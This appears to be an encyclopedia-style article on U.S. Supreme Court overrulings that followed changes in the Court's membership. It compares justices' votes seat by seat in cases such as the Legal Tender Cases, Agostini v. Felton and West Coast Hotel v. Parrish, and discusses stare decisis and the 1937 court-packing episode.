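# Precedent reversals following changes in Supreme Court membership

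## Precedent, overruling and how the Court's membership changes

The nine justices of the United States Supreme Court have the final say on what the Constitution and federal statutes mean. Each of their decisions becomes a precedent, which later courts treat as a reason, or a duty, to decide the same way. The Court occasionally overrules one of its own precedents, declaring that it is no longer law. Some of the best-known overrulings came soon after new justices joined, and since the 1870s lawyers and scholars have argued about how much the new appointments explain them. The question also matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers propose systems that defer to current law, and the law those systems follow could change when a justice dies or retires.

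### Who has to follow a precedent

Stare decisis, Latin for "to stand by things decided", is the practice of following precedent. American courts took it from the English common law. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1765 that judges should keep to former precedents unless these were "flatly absurd or unjust", as the Congressional Research Service recounted in 2018. How strictly judges follow a precedent today depends on which court set it and which court is applying it.

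Lower courts must follow the Supreme Court without exception. Barrett (2013), in *Precedent and Jurisprudential Disagreement*, called this vertical stare decisis. Amy Coney Barrett was a law professor at the time and has been a justice since 2020. Horizontal stare decisis, a court's duty to follow its own past decisions, varies more in strength. Federal trial judges hardly recognize it. In the courts of appeals, which are between the trial courts and the Supreme Court, ordinary panels treat it as nearly absolute, and only the full court, which rarely sits, may overrule a panel. The Supreme Court treats it as a policy that the justices may set aside for good enough reason.

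Part of the explanation is practical. If every federal judge could discard a Supreme Court decision that seemed wrong, federal law would differ from one courthouse to the next. The justices hear too few cases to resolve those differences one by one. Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* counts 57 argued cases that they decided by written opinion in the term that ended in mid-2026. But no higher court can correct the Supreme Court's errors. If the justices could never revisit their own decisions, a mistake about the Constitution would last until the country amended the document.

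The Court presumes that its precedents should stand. Justice Lewis Powell warned that without this presumption the Constitution would be "nothing more than what five Justices say it is". According to the Congressional Research Service, the justices have required a "special justification", or at least "strong grounds", to overrule a precedent, which means more than a belief that it was wrong. They consider, for example, whether lower courts can apply the precedent and whether people and institutions have made plans that rely on it. They have never published a full list of these considerations or said how much weight each one carries, and nobody outside the Court can enforce the presumption against them.

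### Distinguishing, narrowing and overruling

A court that doubts a precedent has milder options than overruling it. It can distinguish the precedent by finding that the new case differs in a fact or point of law that matters, so the old ruling does not govern it. The Supreme Court can also narrow a precedent, limiting its reach while leaving it in force.

Courts distinguished *Wilko v. Swan*, then narrowed it, and finally overruled it. In 1953 the Supreme Court decided in *Wilko* that investors who had agreed in advance to settle disputes by private arbitration could still go to court under the Securities Act of 1933. Lower courts distinguished the case when the investor had agreed to arbitrate after the dispute began. In *Shearson/American Express v. McMahon* (1987), the justices declined to read the same words in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 the same way, which confined *Wilko*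 to the 1933 Act. They overruled *Wilko* in *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express, Inc.* (1989).

The investors in the 1989 case had put about $400,000 into securities, lost money and sued their broker. A court of appeals sent them to arbitration, reasoning that later decisions had reduced *Wilko* to "obsolescence". Five justices agreed that *Wilko* was wrong and affirmed the result, but they said the court of appeals should not have rejected it on its own authority. A lower court must follow a Supreme Court decision that directly governs a case, even if the decision rests on reasons that the justices have since rejected elsewhere, "leaving to this Court the prerogative of overruling its own decisions". The four dissenters agreed on this point. Justice John Paul Stevens called the lower court's step "an indefensible brand of judicial activism" and listed seven trial-court decisions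 that had done the same after 1987.

The Court repeated the rule eight years later in *Agostini v. Felton* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1997). In *Aguilar v. Felton* (1985), it had held that New York City could not send public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons under a federal program. The city obeyed a court order to stop and spent millions of dollars on mobile classrooms and leased sites instead. Later decisions undercut *Aguilar*'s reasoning, and the city asked the trial court to lift the order. The trial judge refused because *Aguilar* still stood. In *Agostini*, the Court overruled *Aguilar* and reversed the judgment, even though it said the trial judge had been correct to deny the request. The majority wrote that lower courts should not conclude that newer cases have overruled an older one "by implication". Under this rule, people go on living under a precedent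 that most lawyers expect to fall, but everyone knows which decision governs until the Court overrules it.

The date of an overruling can be uncertain because the justices do not always say plainly that they are overruling a precedent. The law review article *Overruled by Implication* points out that the Court sometimes discards a holding by deciding a later case in conflict with it. Another article, *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts*, describes what happened to the *Lemon* test, a set of questions from 1971 for deciding whether government had become too involved with religion. For decades justices criticized the test, and in a number of cases ignored it, without overruling it. In 2022 Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that it had "long ago" abandoned the test, but did not explain when. The dissenters thought the 2022 opinion was the first official overruling.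 Anyone who wants to connect an overruling with an appointment has to settle such dates first, because a different date can mean a different set of justices.

### Why constitutional precedents fall more easily

Congress can rewrite a statute that the Court has misread, but correcting a misreading of the Constitution from outside the Court takes an amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of 2018, amendments had undone only five Supreme Court precedents. The *Agostini* majority gave this as the reason stare decisis is "at its weakest" in constitutional cases, where in practice only the Court can correct its own mistakes. Barrett described the resulting presumption in favor of precedent as very strong for statutes, medium for judge-made common law, and weak for the Constitution.

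Stevens argued in *Rodriguez de Quijas* that Congress had chosen to leave *Wilko* alone for three and a half decades, and that the justices owed that choice much the same respect that lower courts owe the Supreme Court. Congress's silence is uncertain evidence of approval, since it leaves many laws untouched for lack of time or votes. Still, the majority accepted that the Court is "normally and properly reluctant" to overturn its readings of statutes. It made an exception, reasoning that similar statutes should have similar meanings and that *Wilko* undermined the policy of another statute, which favored arbitration. Statutory precedents are therefore harder to overrule than constitutional ones, but a bare majority can still overrule them.

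It follows that new justices have the freest hand in constitutional law, where Congress also has the least power to answer them.

### How justices reach the Court

According to CNN's *Supreme Court Nominations Fast Facts* (2026), Article II of the Constitution has the president nominate justices with the "advice and consent" of the Senate. In practice, a majority of senators must vote to confirm. Justices serve for life, so a seat opens only when one dies, chooses to leave, or is impeached and removed by Congress, which has never happened. Vacancies therefore occur unevenly. Jimmy Carter had none to fill in his four-year term, while Donald Trump filled three in his first term.

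The unevenness is due partly to chance and partly to planning. Supreme 13's *Supreme Court Justices Shouldn't Choose Their Successors* counts seven justices since 1991 who retired when a president of matching ideology could name the successor. Supreme 13 campaigns to enlarge the Court and so has a stake in the point, but the count is easy to check against the public record. Control of the Senate also matters. Stanton (2026), in *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity*, recalls that after Justice Antonin Scalia died in 2016, Republican senators refused to confirm Barack Obama's nominee, Merrick Garland, saying it was an election year. Trump filled the seat in 2017. When Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in 2020, also an election year, a Republican Senate confirmed Barrett.

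Republican presidents appointed six of the nine current justices. George H. W. Bush appointed Clarence Thomas (1991); George W. Bush appointed Chief Justice John Roberts (2005) and Samuel Alito (2006); and Trump appointed Gorsuch (2017), Brett Kavanaugh (2018) and Barrett (2020). Obama appointed Sonia Sotomayor (2009) and Elena Kagan (2010), and Joe Biden appointed Ketanji Brown Jackson (2022). The six Republican appointees do not always vote together. Of the 57 decisions that Supreme Court Report tallied for the 2025 term, 23 were unanimous, and in 13 the six voted against the other three.

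As of early December 2026, no justice had announced a retirement, and Trump had made no nomination to the Court in his second term. Alito, who is 76, said in October that he would stay through the new term, according to Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* (2026). Democrats won the Senate in November and will control it from January 2027. Alito has since told people close to him that he does not intend to retire immediately, according to a New York Times report cited in Political Wire's *Alito Will Not Retire From Supreme Court Immediately* (2026). If a seat opens, Democrats might keep it empty until after the 2028 election. Michael Fragoso, who was chief counsel to the Republican leader Mitch McConnell, told Roll Call that holding a seat open for about six months had been challenging and that doing so for a year and a half would be much harder.

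Filling a vacancy does not necessarily change the Court's decisions. If Trump had replaced Alito with a younger justice who held the same views, the majority would have stayed the same.

### Comparing the votes

One can find out whether new appointments produced an overruling by comparing the votes in the old and new cases seat by seat. The majority may have changed because a new justice voted differently from the one who left (replacement), because a sitting justice voted differently from before (conversion), or both.

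The test starts with the votes in the original case and replaces only the votes of departed justices with those of the newcomers. If this yields the new majority, replacement was enough. The test then returns to the original votes and updates only those of the justices who sat in both cases. If this yields the new majority, conversion was enough. The overruling is classified as both if it needed replacement and conversion together, or if either alone was enough. Overruling a 5–4 precedent takes one changed vote, a 7–2 precedent three, and a unanimous precedent five.

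*Aguilar* and *Agostini* make a convenient example. The table gives each justice's vote on whether the city could send its teachers into religious schools.

| Justice in 1985 | Vote | Same seat in 1997 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger (chief justice) | Allow | Rehnquist (chief justice) | Allow |
| Brennan | Forbid | Souter | Forbid |
| White | Allow | Ginsburg | Forbid |
| Marshall | Forbid | Thomas | Allow |
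| Blackmun | Forbid | Breyer | Forbid |
| Powell | Forbid | Kennedy | Allow |
| Rehnquist | Allow | Scalia | Allow |
| Stevens | Forbid | Stevens | Forbid |
| O'Connor | Allow | O'Connor | Allow |

The Court went from forbidding the program 5–4 to allowing it 5–4 entirely because its membership changed. William Rehnquist, Stevens and Sandra Day O'Connor sat in both cases, and none of them changed position. In two seats, a new justice voted to allow the program after their predecessor had voted to forbid it, and in a third seat the reverse happened.

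The majority in *Agostini* instead attributed the result to a change in the law between 1985 and 1997, and denied that the Court was merely inclined to decide differently. The votes cannot show whether the change in law or the change in membership explains the result, partly because the new justices had helped to make the intervening law. In *Zobrest v. Catalina Foothills School District* (1993), on which the *Agostini* majority relied heavily, three of the five justices in the majority had joined the Court since *Aguilar*. Ginsburg worried in her *Agostini* dissent that the ruling would invite litigants to reopen old cases by speculating on changes in the Court's membership, a fear the majority thought overstated.

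Votes also don't show the justices' motives. Barrett distinguished cases in which the justices accept their predecessors' standard but think it was misapplied from cases in which they reject the whole method of interpretation behind the old decision. A vote count doesn't separate the two. A vote to keep a precedent is also ambiguous. In *Arizona v. Gant* (2009), about police searches of cars after an arrest, Justice Stephen Breyer would have chosen a different rule if the question had been new, but voted to keep the existing one because it had not done enough harm. The justices in the original case ask what the law is, while those in the later case must also ask whether an error is worth correcting, so comparing their votes means comparing answers to somewhat different questions.

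The method reveals little about old precedents. No justice who decided *Wilko* in 1953 was still on the Court when *Rodriguez de Quijas* overruled it in 1989, so conversion was impossible and the overruling counts as replacement by default. Comparing the overruling with the most recent related case also helps. Anthony Kennedy took Powell's seat after *McMahon* in 1987 and voted in *Rodriguez de Quijas* as Powell had in *McMahon*, and the 5–4 division on arbitration under the securities laws stayed the same.

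No comparison can show how the old Court would have voted on the new record. The justices who decided *Aguilar* had not seen twelve years of leased classrooms or the later religion cases, and some of them might have changed their minds. Of the five justices in the 1985 majority, only Stevens remained to hear the new arguments, and he dissented.

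## The paper money cases of 1870 and 1871

The first well-known reversal by new appointees was also one of the fastest. In February 1870 the Supreme Court held that a creditor could refuse the government's paper money for a debt older than the law that created it. Fifteen months later, with two new justices, the Court held that creditors had to accept paper money for such debts.

### Mrs. Hepburn's debt

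Before the Civil War, a debt in dollars meant a debt in gold or silver coin. By early 1862 the banks had stopped paying out coin, the Treasury was nearly empty and the Union army was unpaid. On February 25 Congress authorized $150 million in government notes, soon known as greenbacks, which the Treasury did not have to exchange for coin. Congress also made them legal tender, so creditors had to accept them at face value for "all debts, public and private", apart from import duties and the interest on government bonds. Later acts raised the authorized total to $450 million. The notes lost value as the war went on, and in July 1864 one dollar in gold cost $2.85 in paper.

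*Hepburn v. Griswold* began with a private loan. According to the Supreme Court's report of the case, a Mrs. Hepburn of Kentucky promised in 1860 to pay Henry Griswold $11,250 on February 20, 1862, five days before the Legal Tender Act. She missed the date. When Griswold sued, she offered $12,720 in greenbacks to cover the debt, interest and some costs. A Louisville judge accepted the payment, Kentucky's highest court rejected it, and she appealed to the Supreme Court.

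Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote for the majority that Griswold was entitled to coin. Chase started from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), which lets Congress use any means that is "appropriate" and "plainly adapted" to one of its listed powers, as long as it fits the letter and spirit of the Constitution. Nobody doubted that Congress could issue notes to pay for a war, but Chase objected to forcing them on people who had lent coin. Government notes that were not legal tender had circulated alongside the greenbacks during the war without a discount. Chase inferred that people took government paper because they could pay taxes with it, and that the legal tender clause had added little. The argument from the war power also seemed to him to have no limit. Every federal power involves spending money, so by the same reasoning Congress could have made paper legal tender in order to run the post office.

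Chase then turned to fairness. The Constitution forbids the states to impair contracts, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law. Chase wrote that nobody would think it lawful to make a buyer who had contracted for a hundred acres accept fifty or seventy-five, and that a creditor paid in depreciated notes was in the same position.

Justice Samuel Miller dissented, joined by Noah Swayne and David Davis. Miller recalled that the government had been spending over a million dollars a day when its credit was almost gone. He argued that a note with no interest and no redemption date would have become worthless if nobody had to accept it, but would always find takers if it could pay any debt in the country. He said the ban on impairing contracts applied to the states and not to Congress, which had passed bankruptcy laws that cancelled debts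 outright. As for property, he argued that a declaration of war could cut the value of every merchant ship by a quarter, and no one called that unconstitutional. Miller concluded that Congress should judge how necessary a measure was. Fifteen of the sixteen state courts that had considered the law had upheld it.

Both sides accepted *McCulloch*. They disagreed mainly about how much the legal tender clause had helped to win the war, a question of fact and degree that precedent could not settle.

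### The second decision

Chase announced the decision on February 7, 1870. President Ulysses Grant nominated William Strong and Joseph Bradley to the Court the same day. The Court decided to hear the question again within weeks, once both men had taken their seats.

The Supreme Court reconsidered *Hepburn* in two suits, reported together as the *Legal Tender Cases*. In *Knox v. Lee*, the Confederate authorities in Texas had seized 608 sheep from a Mrs. Lee, a loyal Unionist in Pennsylvania, and sold them to Knox. She won $7,368 in damages, and the trial judge told the jury that Knox could pay in greenbacks. That obligation arose after the 1862 Act, so *Hepburn* did not cover it. *Parker v. Davis* did raise the *Hepburn* question, because it concerned a land sale contract made before the Act. Four justices voted against reopening the matter. In May 1871 the Court announced, without yet giving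 reasons, that the Act was valid for debts incurred before or after its passage.

Strong began the majority opinion with the consequences of following *Hepburn*. Most debts then outstanding dated from after February 1862, and Strong thought the reasoning in *Hepburn* would make those payable only in gold too. Borrowers who had expected to repay in paper would then owe more. Reliance, which usually favors keeping a precedent, here favored overruling it, because *Hepburn* was barely a year old and people had been using greenbacks for nine years.

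On the Constitution, Strong largely adopted Miller's position and extended it. He argued that Congress could derive a power from several of its listed powers combined, and that a government must have the means to preserve itself. He also used an opinion Chase himself had written in late 1869, which upheld a ten percent tax that Congress had imposed on state bank notes to drive them out of circulation. If Congress could protect its currency by eliminating competing notes, Strong saw no reason why it could not do so directly by making the currency legal tender.

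In the most original part of the opinion, Strong answered the hundred-acres example by distinguishing a promise to deliver a particular thing, such as land or grain, from a promise to pay dollars, which he treated as a promise to pay whatever the law recognizes as money when payment falls due. Congress had reduced the gold in the dollar by about six percent in 1834, and debtors kept paying old debts with the lighter coins. Nobody had called that a breach of contract. The example is a good one, though six percent was far less than the losses creditors faced in 1864.

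Strong gave fewer reasons for overruling so recent a precedent. He wrote that *Hepburn* was decided by a divided Court with fewer justices than the law required, whereas a full Court had heard the new cases. Chase replied that the Court had been full in *Hepburn* too. He was right about the vote in November 1869, when the law provided for eight justices. The number rose to nine on the first Monday of December, and only seven were sitting when Chase read the opinion in February 1870, so Strong was right about that date.

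Bradley, in a separate opinion, discussed precedent more frankly. On a question of government power, he would not accept an erroneous ruling unless the justices had made it with "reasonable unanimity" and the country had acquiesced in it. A recent decision by a bare majority at a time of public excitement did not meet that test. But *Knox* was also decided by a bare majority at a time of public excitement, so the next appointees could have used Bradley's test to discard it.

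### Seat by seat

The table shows the votes on whether greenbacks could pay debts from before the Act. The names of the presidents who appointed the justices who sat in 1871 come from the Court reporter's list in Wallace, *Cases Argued and Adjudged in the Supreme Court of the United States*.

| Justice in *Hepburn* | Vote | Same seat in *Knox* | Appointed by | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase (chief justice) | No | Chase | Lincoln | No |
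| Nelson | No | Nelson | Tyler | No |
| Clifford | No | Clifford | Buchanan | No |
| Field | No | Field | Lincoln | No |
| Grier | No | Strong | Grant | Yes |
| Swayne | Yes | Swayne | Lincoln | Yes |
| Miller | Yes | Miller | Lincoln | Yes |
| Davis | Yes | Davis | Lincoln | Yes |
| (no such seat) | – | Bradley | Grant | Yes |

The reversal needed both Strong's and Bradley's appointments. The *Hepburn* vote was 5–3 against the Act, and replacing Robert Grier with Strong alone would have made it 4–4. An evenly divided Court leaves the lower court's judgment in place and sets no precedent, so Parker would have had to take greenbacks for the land, but *Hepburn* would have remained the law. The fifth vote to overrule it came from Bradley, who filled the seat that Congress had added in the Judiciary Act of April 1869. He had no predecessor, so the method has to count his vote as an addition.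 If Bradley had joined while Grier stayed, the Court would have upheld *Hepburn* 5–4.

All seven justices who sat in both cases voted the same way each time, so the reversal was not due to any of them changing their minds. Chase wrote in dissent that it came from "no change in the opinions of those who concurred in the former judgment".

Grier's vote complicates the count but not the result. He was in his mid-seventies and failing. *Legal Tender Cases*, an encyclopedia entry, describes him as so senile that the other justices persuaded him to resign, and faults Chase for including him in a precarious majority. Grier had first favored the Act in the justices' private discussions, then changed sides. His reasoning also differed from the others'. He thought Congress had never meant the Act to cover older debts, and agreed that it was unconstitutional only if it did. The justices voted on November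 27, 1869, and approved the opinion on January 29, 1870. Chase planned to deliver it two days later but gave the dissenters another week to write, during which Grier's resignation took effect. This is why some accounts give the vote as 5–3 and others as 4–3. Even without Grier, Strong and Bradley turn 4–3 against the Act into 5–4 in favor.

The justices' party predicted their votes better than which president had appointed them. Lincoln's five appointees split three to two. vLex's *Court-Packing Plans* describes the *Hepburn* vote as strictly along party lines, but that is true only if Chase, who had served in Lincoln's cabinet, counts as a Democrat.

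### Chase against Chase

Chase had been Secretary of the Treasury when Congress passed the Act, and had issued the notes. Strong pointed out in his opinion that the head of the Treasury had told Congress the legal tender clause was necessary.

Chase answered that none of his reports to Congress had proposed making the notes legal tender, and that he had disliked the idea. But the government needed the notes urgently, and disagreement over the legal tender clause was holding up the bill. When a House committee asked for the Treasury's view in January 1862, Chase wrote that the clause was necessary. "Examination and reflection under more propitious circumstances" had since persuaded him that this was a mistake.

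Critics could reasonably doubt whether Chase, a former Treasury Secretary, should have judged the question. Still, he did change his mind, and he did so against his own record. The vote comparison does not show this because it counts only votes cast as a justice, and he changed his mind before the first of them.

### Did Grant choose the new justices to reverse *Hepburn*?

Many people at the time believed that President Grant had packed the Court to get the reversal. *Court Packing Controversies* quotes the *Chicago Tribune* of April 1871, which ranked the reversal with *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision denying citizenship to Black Americans, for the damage it did to confidence in the Court. Other papers noted that Strong and Bradley had ties to railroads, which owed large debts from before the war and would save money by repaying them in paper money. Grant's opponents used the packing charge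 in the 1872 election. George F. Hoar, whose brother had been Grant's attorney general, was still answering it in 1896 in a pamphlet, *The charge against President Grant and Attorney General Hoar*. In 1937, when Franklin Roosevelt proposed enlarging the Court, Time's *Judiciary* described the events of 1870 as "highly suggestive of packing".

The first of the accusation's two claims is that Republicans in Congress created the ninth seat to control the Court's decisions. Congress had let the Court shrink under Andrew Johnson and enlarged it once Grant was in office, which looks partisan. *Court Packing Controversies* summarizes the work of the historian Stanley Kutler, who found little evidence that the 1866 reduction was partisan. Johnson signed it, and both he and Congress thought ten seats were too many. The new seat is also hard to tie to *Hepburn* because Congress created it in April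 1869, more than seven months before the justices voted, although newspapers had carried rumors of an adverse ruling since the previous December. Braver (2020) argues more generally that earlier changes to the Court's size carried few of the dangers that packing would carry today.

The other claim is that Grant picked Strong and Bradley for their votes. Strong had already upheld the Act as a judge in Pennsylvania. The best evidence is the diary of Hamilton Fish, Grant's Secretary of State, which the economic historian Sidney Ratner wrote about in 1935. According to Fish, Grant wanted the Court to uphold the Act, knew how Strong had ruled, and "had reason to believe" that Bradley leaned the same way. Fish also recorded that Grant asked neither man for a declaration and had promised not to exact a pledge. Ratner concluded that it was unjust to say Grant had packed the Court. Fish was a loyal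 colleague with a motive to protect Grant, but he would probably not have recorded Grant's hopes for the outcome if that had been his only purpose.

Grant was choosing nominees before the ruling, so the nominations of Strong and Bradley were not a sudden response to it. He had first nominated Attorney General Ebenezer Hoar, whom the Senate rejected, and Edwin Stanton, who died four days after being nominated. He had settled on Strong by early January, a month before Chase read the opinion. Grier, who voted with Chase, had recommended Bradley.

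The evidence suggests that Grant wanted a particular result and chose nominees likely to deliver it, without making a deal with them. Such nominees would not have been hard to find. Many state courts had upheld the Act, so most prominent Republican lawyers would probably have voted as Strong and Bradley did.

At least one judge anticipated the reversal. In *Martin's Executors v. Martin* (1870), the New Jersey Court of Chancery observed that the two justices about to join the Supreme Court might side with the *Hepburn* minority. It treated the question as unsettled and gave its own view, as if the Supreme Court had never ruled. Under the rule the Supreme Court later stated in *Rodriguez de Quijas*, a lower court may not do this, even if it correctly predicts a reversal.

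### How the reversal became settled law

*Knox* left open whether Congress could make paper money legal tender in peacetime. Strong had relied heavily on the wartime emergency, and Bradley had written that Congress should use the power only on "extraordinary and pressing occasions". In 1878, thirteen years after the war, Congress ordered the Treasury to reissue any greenbacks it received. A creditor challenged the reissued notes, and in *Juilliard v. Greenman* (1884) the Supreme Court held that Congress had the power in peacetime as well as in war.

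*Juilliard v. Greenman* (1884) was decided 8–1, with only Stephen Field, the last member of the *Hepburn* majority still on the Court, dissenting. The margin is weaker evidence of persuasion than it appears, because six of the eight had joined since *Knox* and Republican presidents had appointed all six. But Democratic presidents later filled many seats, and no later Court has restored *Hepburn*. As more contracts assumed payment in paper, a return to coin would have disrupted more of them.

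## The change of 1937 and the Roosevelt appointees

In March 1937 the Supreme Court overruled a minimum-wage precedent that the same nine justices had followed ten months earlier. One of them, Owen Roberts, had switched sides, whereas the reversal of 1871 had depended on two new justices. In February President Franklin Roosevelt had proposed enlarging the Court, but he had not yet appointed anyone to it. His first appointee, Hugo Black, joined in August, and seven more followed by early 1943. These appointments changed far more law than Roberts's earlier switch, though popular accounts often merge the two into a single victory of Roosevelt over the old Court.

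### Three minimum wage cases

In *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), the Supreme Court voted 5–3 to strike down a federal law that let a board set minimum wages for women in the District of Columbia. Justice Louis Brandeis did not take part. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty without due process of law, and the majority held that liberty included the freedom to make contracts. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the majority, objected that the board considered only what a worker needed to live on, not what her work was worth. He compared her to a butcher's customer, who is entitled to the food he pays for but not to extra food because he needs it. Chief Justice William Howard Taft dissented, noting that the Court already let legislatures limit working hours. Hours and wage rates together determine what a worker earns, and Taft saw no reason to protect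 the freedom to contract over wages more than the freedom to contract over hours.

New York tried to write a law that would survive *Adkins*. Its 1933 act banned a woman's wage only if it was less than both the value of her work and what she needed to live on. In *Morehead v. New York ex rel. Tipaldo* (1936), five justices, Roberts among them, held that *Adkins* still controlled. The result came as a surprise, according to vLex's *Morehead v. New York Ex Rel. Tipaldo 298 U.S. 587 (1936)*. Two years earlier, in *Nebbia v. New York*, Roberts had written an opinion that upheld New York's control of milk prices and left states broadly free to choose their own economic policies. And two weeks before *Tipaldo*, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the Court had ruled against a federal coal law partly because wages were a matter for the states.

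The third case came from Washington State, where the minimum wage was $14.50 for a 48-hour week. Elsie Parrish, a hotel chambermaid, sued for the difference between her pay and the minimum. The state's supreme court ruled for her and declined to treat *Adkins* as decisive. Under the rule in *Rodriguez de Quijas*, set half a century later, a lower court could do so only by distinguishing the precedent. Yet the U.S. Supreme Court justices on both sides agreed that Washington's law was essentially the same as the one in *Adkins*.

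In *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937), the Court upheld Washington State's minimum wage law for women 5–4 and overruled *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Constitution protects liberty but does not mention freedom of contract, and that reasonable regulation in the community's interest is due process. His reasons for reopening the question included the close vote in *Adkins* and the Depression, which had left taxpayers to support workers whose wages did not cover the cost of living. Justice George Sutherland, who had written the *Adkins* opinion, replied in dissent that a depression could not alter what the Constitution meant, and that the people should amend it if it blocked desirable laws.

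The table gives each justice's vote on whether minimum wage laws for women were valid.

| Justice in 1923 | *Adkins* | Same seat in 1936 and 1937 | *Tipaldo* | *Parrish* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taft (chief justice) | Valid | Hughes (chief justice) | Valid | Valid |
| McKenna | Invalid | Stone | Valid | Valid |
| Holmes | Valid | Cardozo | Valid | Valid |
| Brandeis | – | Brandeis | Valid | Valid |
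| Sanford | Valid | Roberts | Invalid | Valid |
| Van Devanter | Invalid | Van Devanter | Invalid | Invalid |
| McReynolds | Invalid | McReynolds | Invalid | Invalid |
| Sutherland | Invalid | Sutherland | Invalid | Invalid |
| Butler | Invalid | Butler | Invalid | Invalid |

Compared with *Tipaldo*, *Parrish* is a pure case of conversion. But none of the four justices who voted in both *Parrish* and *Adkins*, the precedent that the Court actually overruled, changed position. The vote went from 5–3 against minimum wage laws to 5–4 in favor because Harlan Stone, whom Calvin Coolidge appointed in 1925, voted for them where his predecessor had voted against them, and because Brandeis now took part. Roberts voted as his own predecessor, Edward Sanford, had in 1923, so his vote in *Tipaldo* was the exception.

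Respect for precedent had also helped *Adkins* survive. When the Court struck down Arizona's minimum wage law in 1925, all three *Adkins* dissenters were still sitting, but none of them dissented, leaving Brandeis as the only dissenter. Oliver Wendell Holmes, one of the three, said he joined the decision solely because he considered himself bound by *Adkins*.

### The plan to enlarge the Court

In 1935 and 1936 the Court struck down several of the main laws of Roosevelt's New Deal, his program for ending the Depression, and in *Humphrey's Executor* it limited his power to dismiss officials. On February 5, 1937, he asked Congress to let him add one justice for each sitting justice over seventy who did not retire, up to a total of fifteen. Six justices were over seventy. When the Court upheld Washington's minimum wage seven weeks later, many people concluded that Justice Roberts had given in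 to save the Court. That explanation, summed up in a joke about the "switch in time that saved nine," became the standard account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1, 1936 | The Court decides *Tipaldo* |
| October 5–10, 1936 | Roberts votes to hear *Parrish* |
| November 3, 1936 | Roosevelt wins re-election |
| December 19, 1936 | The justices divide 4–4 on *Parrish*, with Stone ill |
| February 5, 1937 | Roosevelt announces his plan |
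| February 10–11, 1937 | Lawyers argue *Jones & Laughlin* |
| March 29, 1937 | The Court announces *Parrish* |
| April 12, 1937 | The Court announces *Jones & Laughlin* |

Roberts voted for the minimum wage in the justices' private conference on December 19, 1936, seven weeks before Roosevelt announced his court-packing plan, so the announcement could not have caused his vote. Stone's absence left the vote at 4–4, and his colleagues held the case for his return because they knew his views from *Tipaldo*. Stone cast the fifth vote in early February. Ho and Quinn (2010), in *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, add that the justices then delayed the opinion to avoid appearing to give in.

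But the December vote rules out the plan as an influence on Roberts only in *Parrish*. *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp.* tested a federal law that protected workers who organized unions. In *Carter Coal*, Roberts had joined a majority that treated labor relations in coal mines as a local matter beyond the reach of Congress. In *Jones & Laughlin*, he joined a 5–4 majority that let Congress regulate labor relations at a steel company because a strike there could disrupt trade between the states. Hughes did not overrule *Carter Coal* and wrote only that it did not control the case. The Court heard arguments in *Jones & Laughlin* a few days after Roosevelt announced his plan, so the plan could have influenced Roberts's vote in that case.

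The plan may not have frightened the justices much. Ho and Quinn note that it met fierce opposition in Congress and among the public even before *Parrish*. Historians who emphasize politics therefore often point to the election. Roosevelt carried 46 of 48 states after a well-known magazine poll had predicted he would lose. *Tipaldo* had also been unpopular, and even the Republican platform of 1936 supported state minimum wage laws for women. This explanation fits the December vote better than the one in October, when by his own account Roberts surprised his colleagues by voting to hear *Parrish* a month before the election. But a vote to hear a case is not a vote on its outcome, and Roberts could have noticed the reaction to *Tipaldo* over the summer.

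### Roberts's own explanation

Roberts wrote an account of the episode in November 1945, after leaving the Court. Felix Frankfurter published it in *Mr. Justice Roberts* (1955), after Roberts had died. Frankfurter was a law professor in 1937 and thought at the time that the two votes were irreconcilable. He later served with Roberts, became his friend, and changed his mind.

According to the memorandum, Roberts based his vote in *Tipaldo* on how New York had argued the case. The state asked the justices to distinguish *Adkins* and insisted that they need not overrule it. Roberts could find no real difference between the two laws and thought the argument "disingenuous and born of timidity". He therefore followed *Adkins* without deciding whether it was right. In *Parrish*, he wrote, the appeal attacked *Adkins* directly, so he had to face that question for the first time.

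Some evidence supports this. *The Court-Packing Plan and the Commerce Clause* reports that Hughes had separately given his biographer the same account of the *Tipaldo* vote. The Court's official summary of *Tipaldo* also begins by stating that the justices consider only the ground on which a party asked for review. Frankfurter also pointed to a case from November 1936, when the Court divided equally over New York's unemployment insurance law with Stone absent. He worked out from the justices' known positions that Roberts must have voted to uphold the law.

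But Pierce Butler's majority opinion in *Tipaldo* went beyond the narrow ground. It defended *Adkins* on the merits and concluded that no state law could set wages for adult women. Roberts joined it without stating any reservation. He later explained that Butler had added this part after a dissent circulated, and admitted that he himself should have written separately. Stone disputed the narrow ground itself at the time, writing that the way a party frames its request for review does not stop the justices from choosing between conflicting precedents.

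Frankfurter went further than the memorandum and asserted that Roberts had been ready to overrule *Adkins* in the spring of 1936 but could not find a majority. This is possible, since Stone, Brandeis and Benjamin Cardozo were prepared to abandon the reasoning of *Adkins* and Roberts would have been the fourth vote, one short of a majority. Hughes argued only that New York's law was different. Roberts recalled saying that he saw no reason to take the case unless the Court was prepared to overrule *Adkins*, and that nobody responded.

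The memorandum is a late account by an interested party. One scholar suspected that Frankfurter had invented it. Friedman rejects that charge in *A reaffirmation* but acknowledges that scholars have often found Roberts's explanation inadequate. The memorandum offers a plausible reason for the *Tipaldo* vote but does not explain why Roberts supported federal power over labor in *Jones & Laughlin* after opposing it in *Carter Coal*.

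### Gradual change in the law

Other historians explain the change through legal doctrine and the way lawyers used it. Cushman (2014), in *The Jurisprudence of the Hughes Court*, calls these accounts "internalist" and those that stress the 1936 election or the court-packing plan "externalist". Internalists think the law changed over a longer period. *Nebbia* had already undermined *Adkins* in 1934 by allowing states to control prices. Congress and the administration's lawyers learned from their early defeats, drafted better laws and chose better test cases. New appointments then pushed doctrine further. Tushnet, in *The Hughes Court*, likewise finds that constitutional law in 1941 differed noticeably from that of 1930 but denies that a sudden revolution occurred in 1937.

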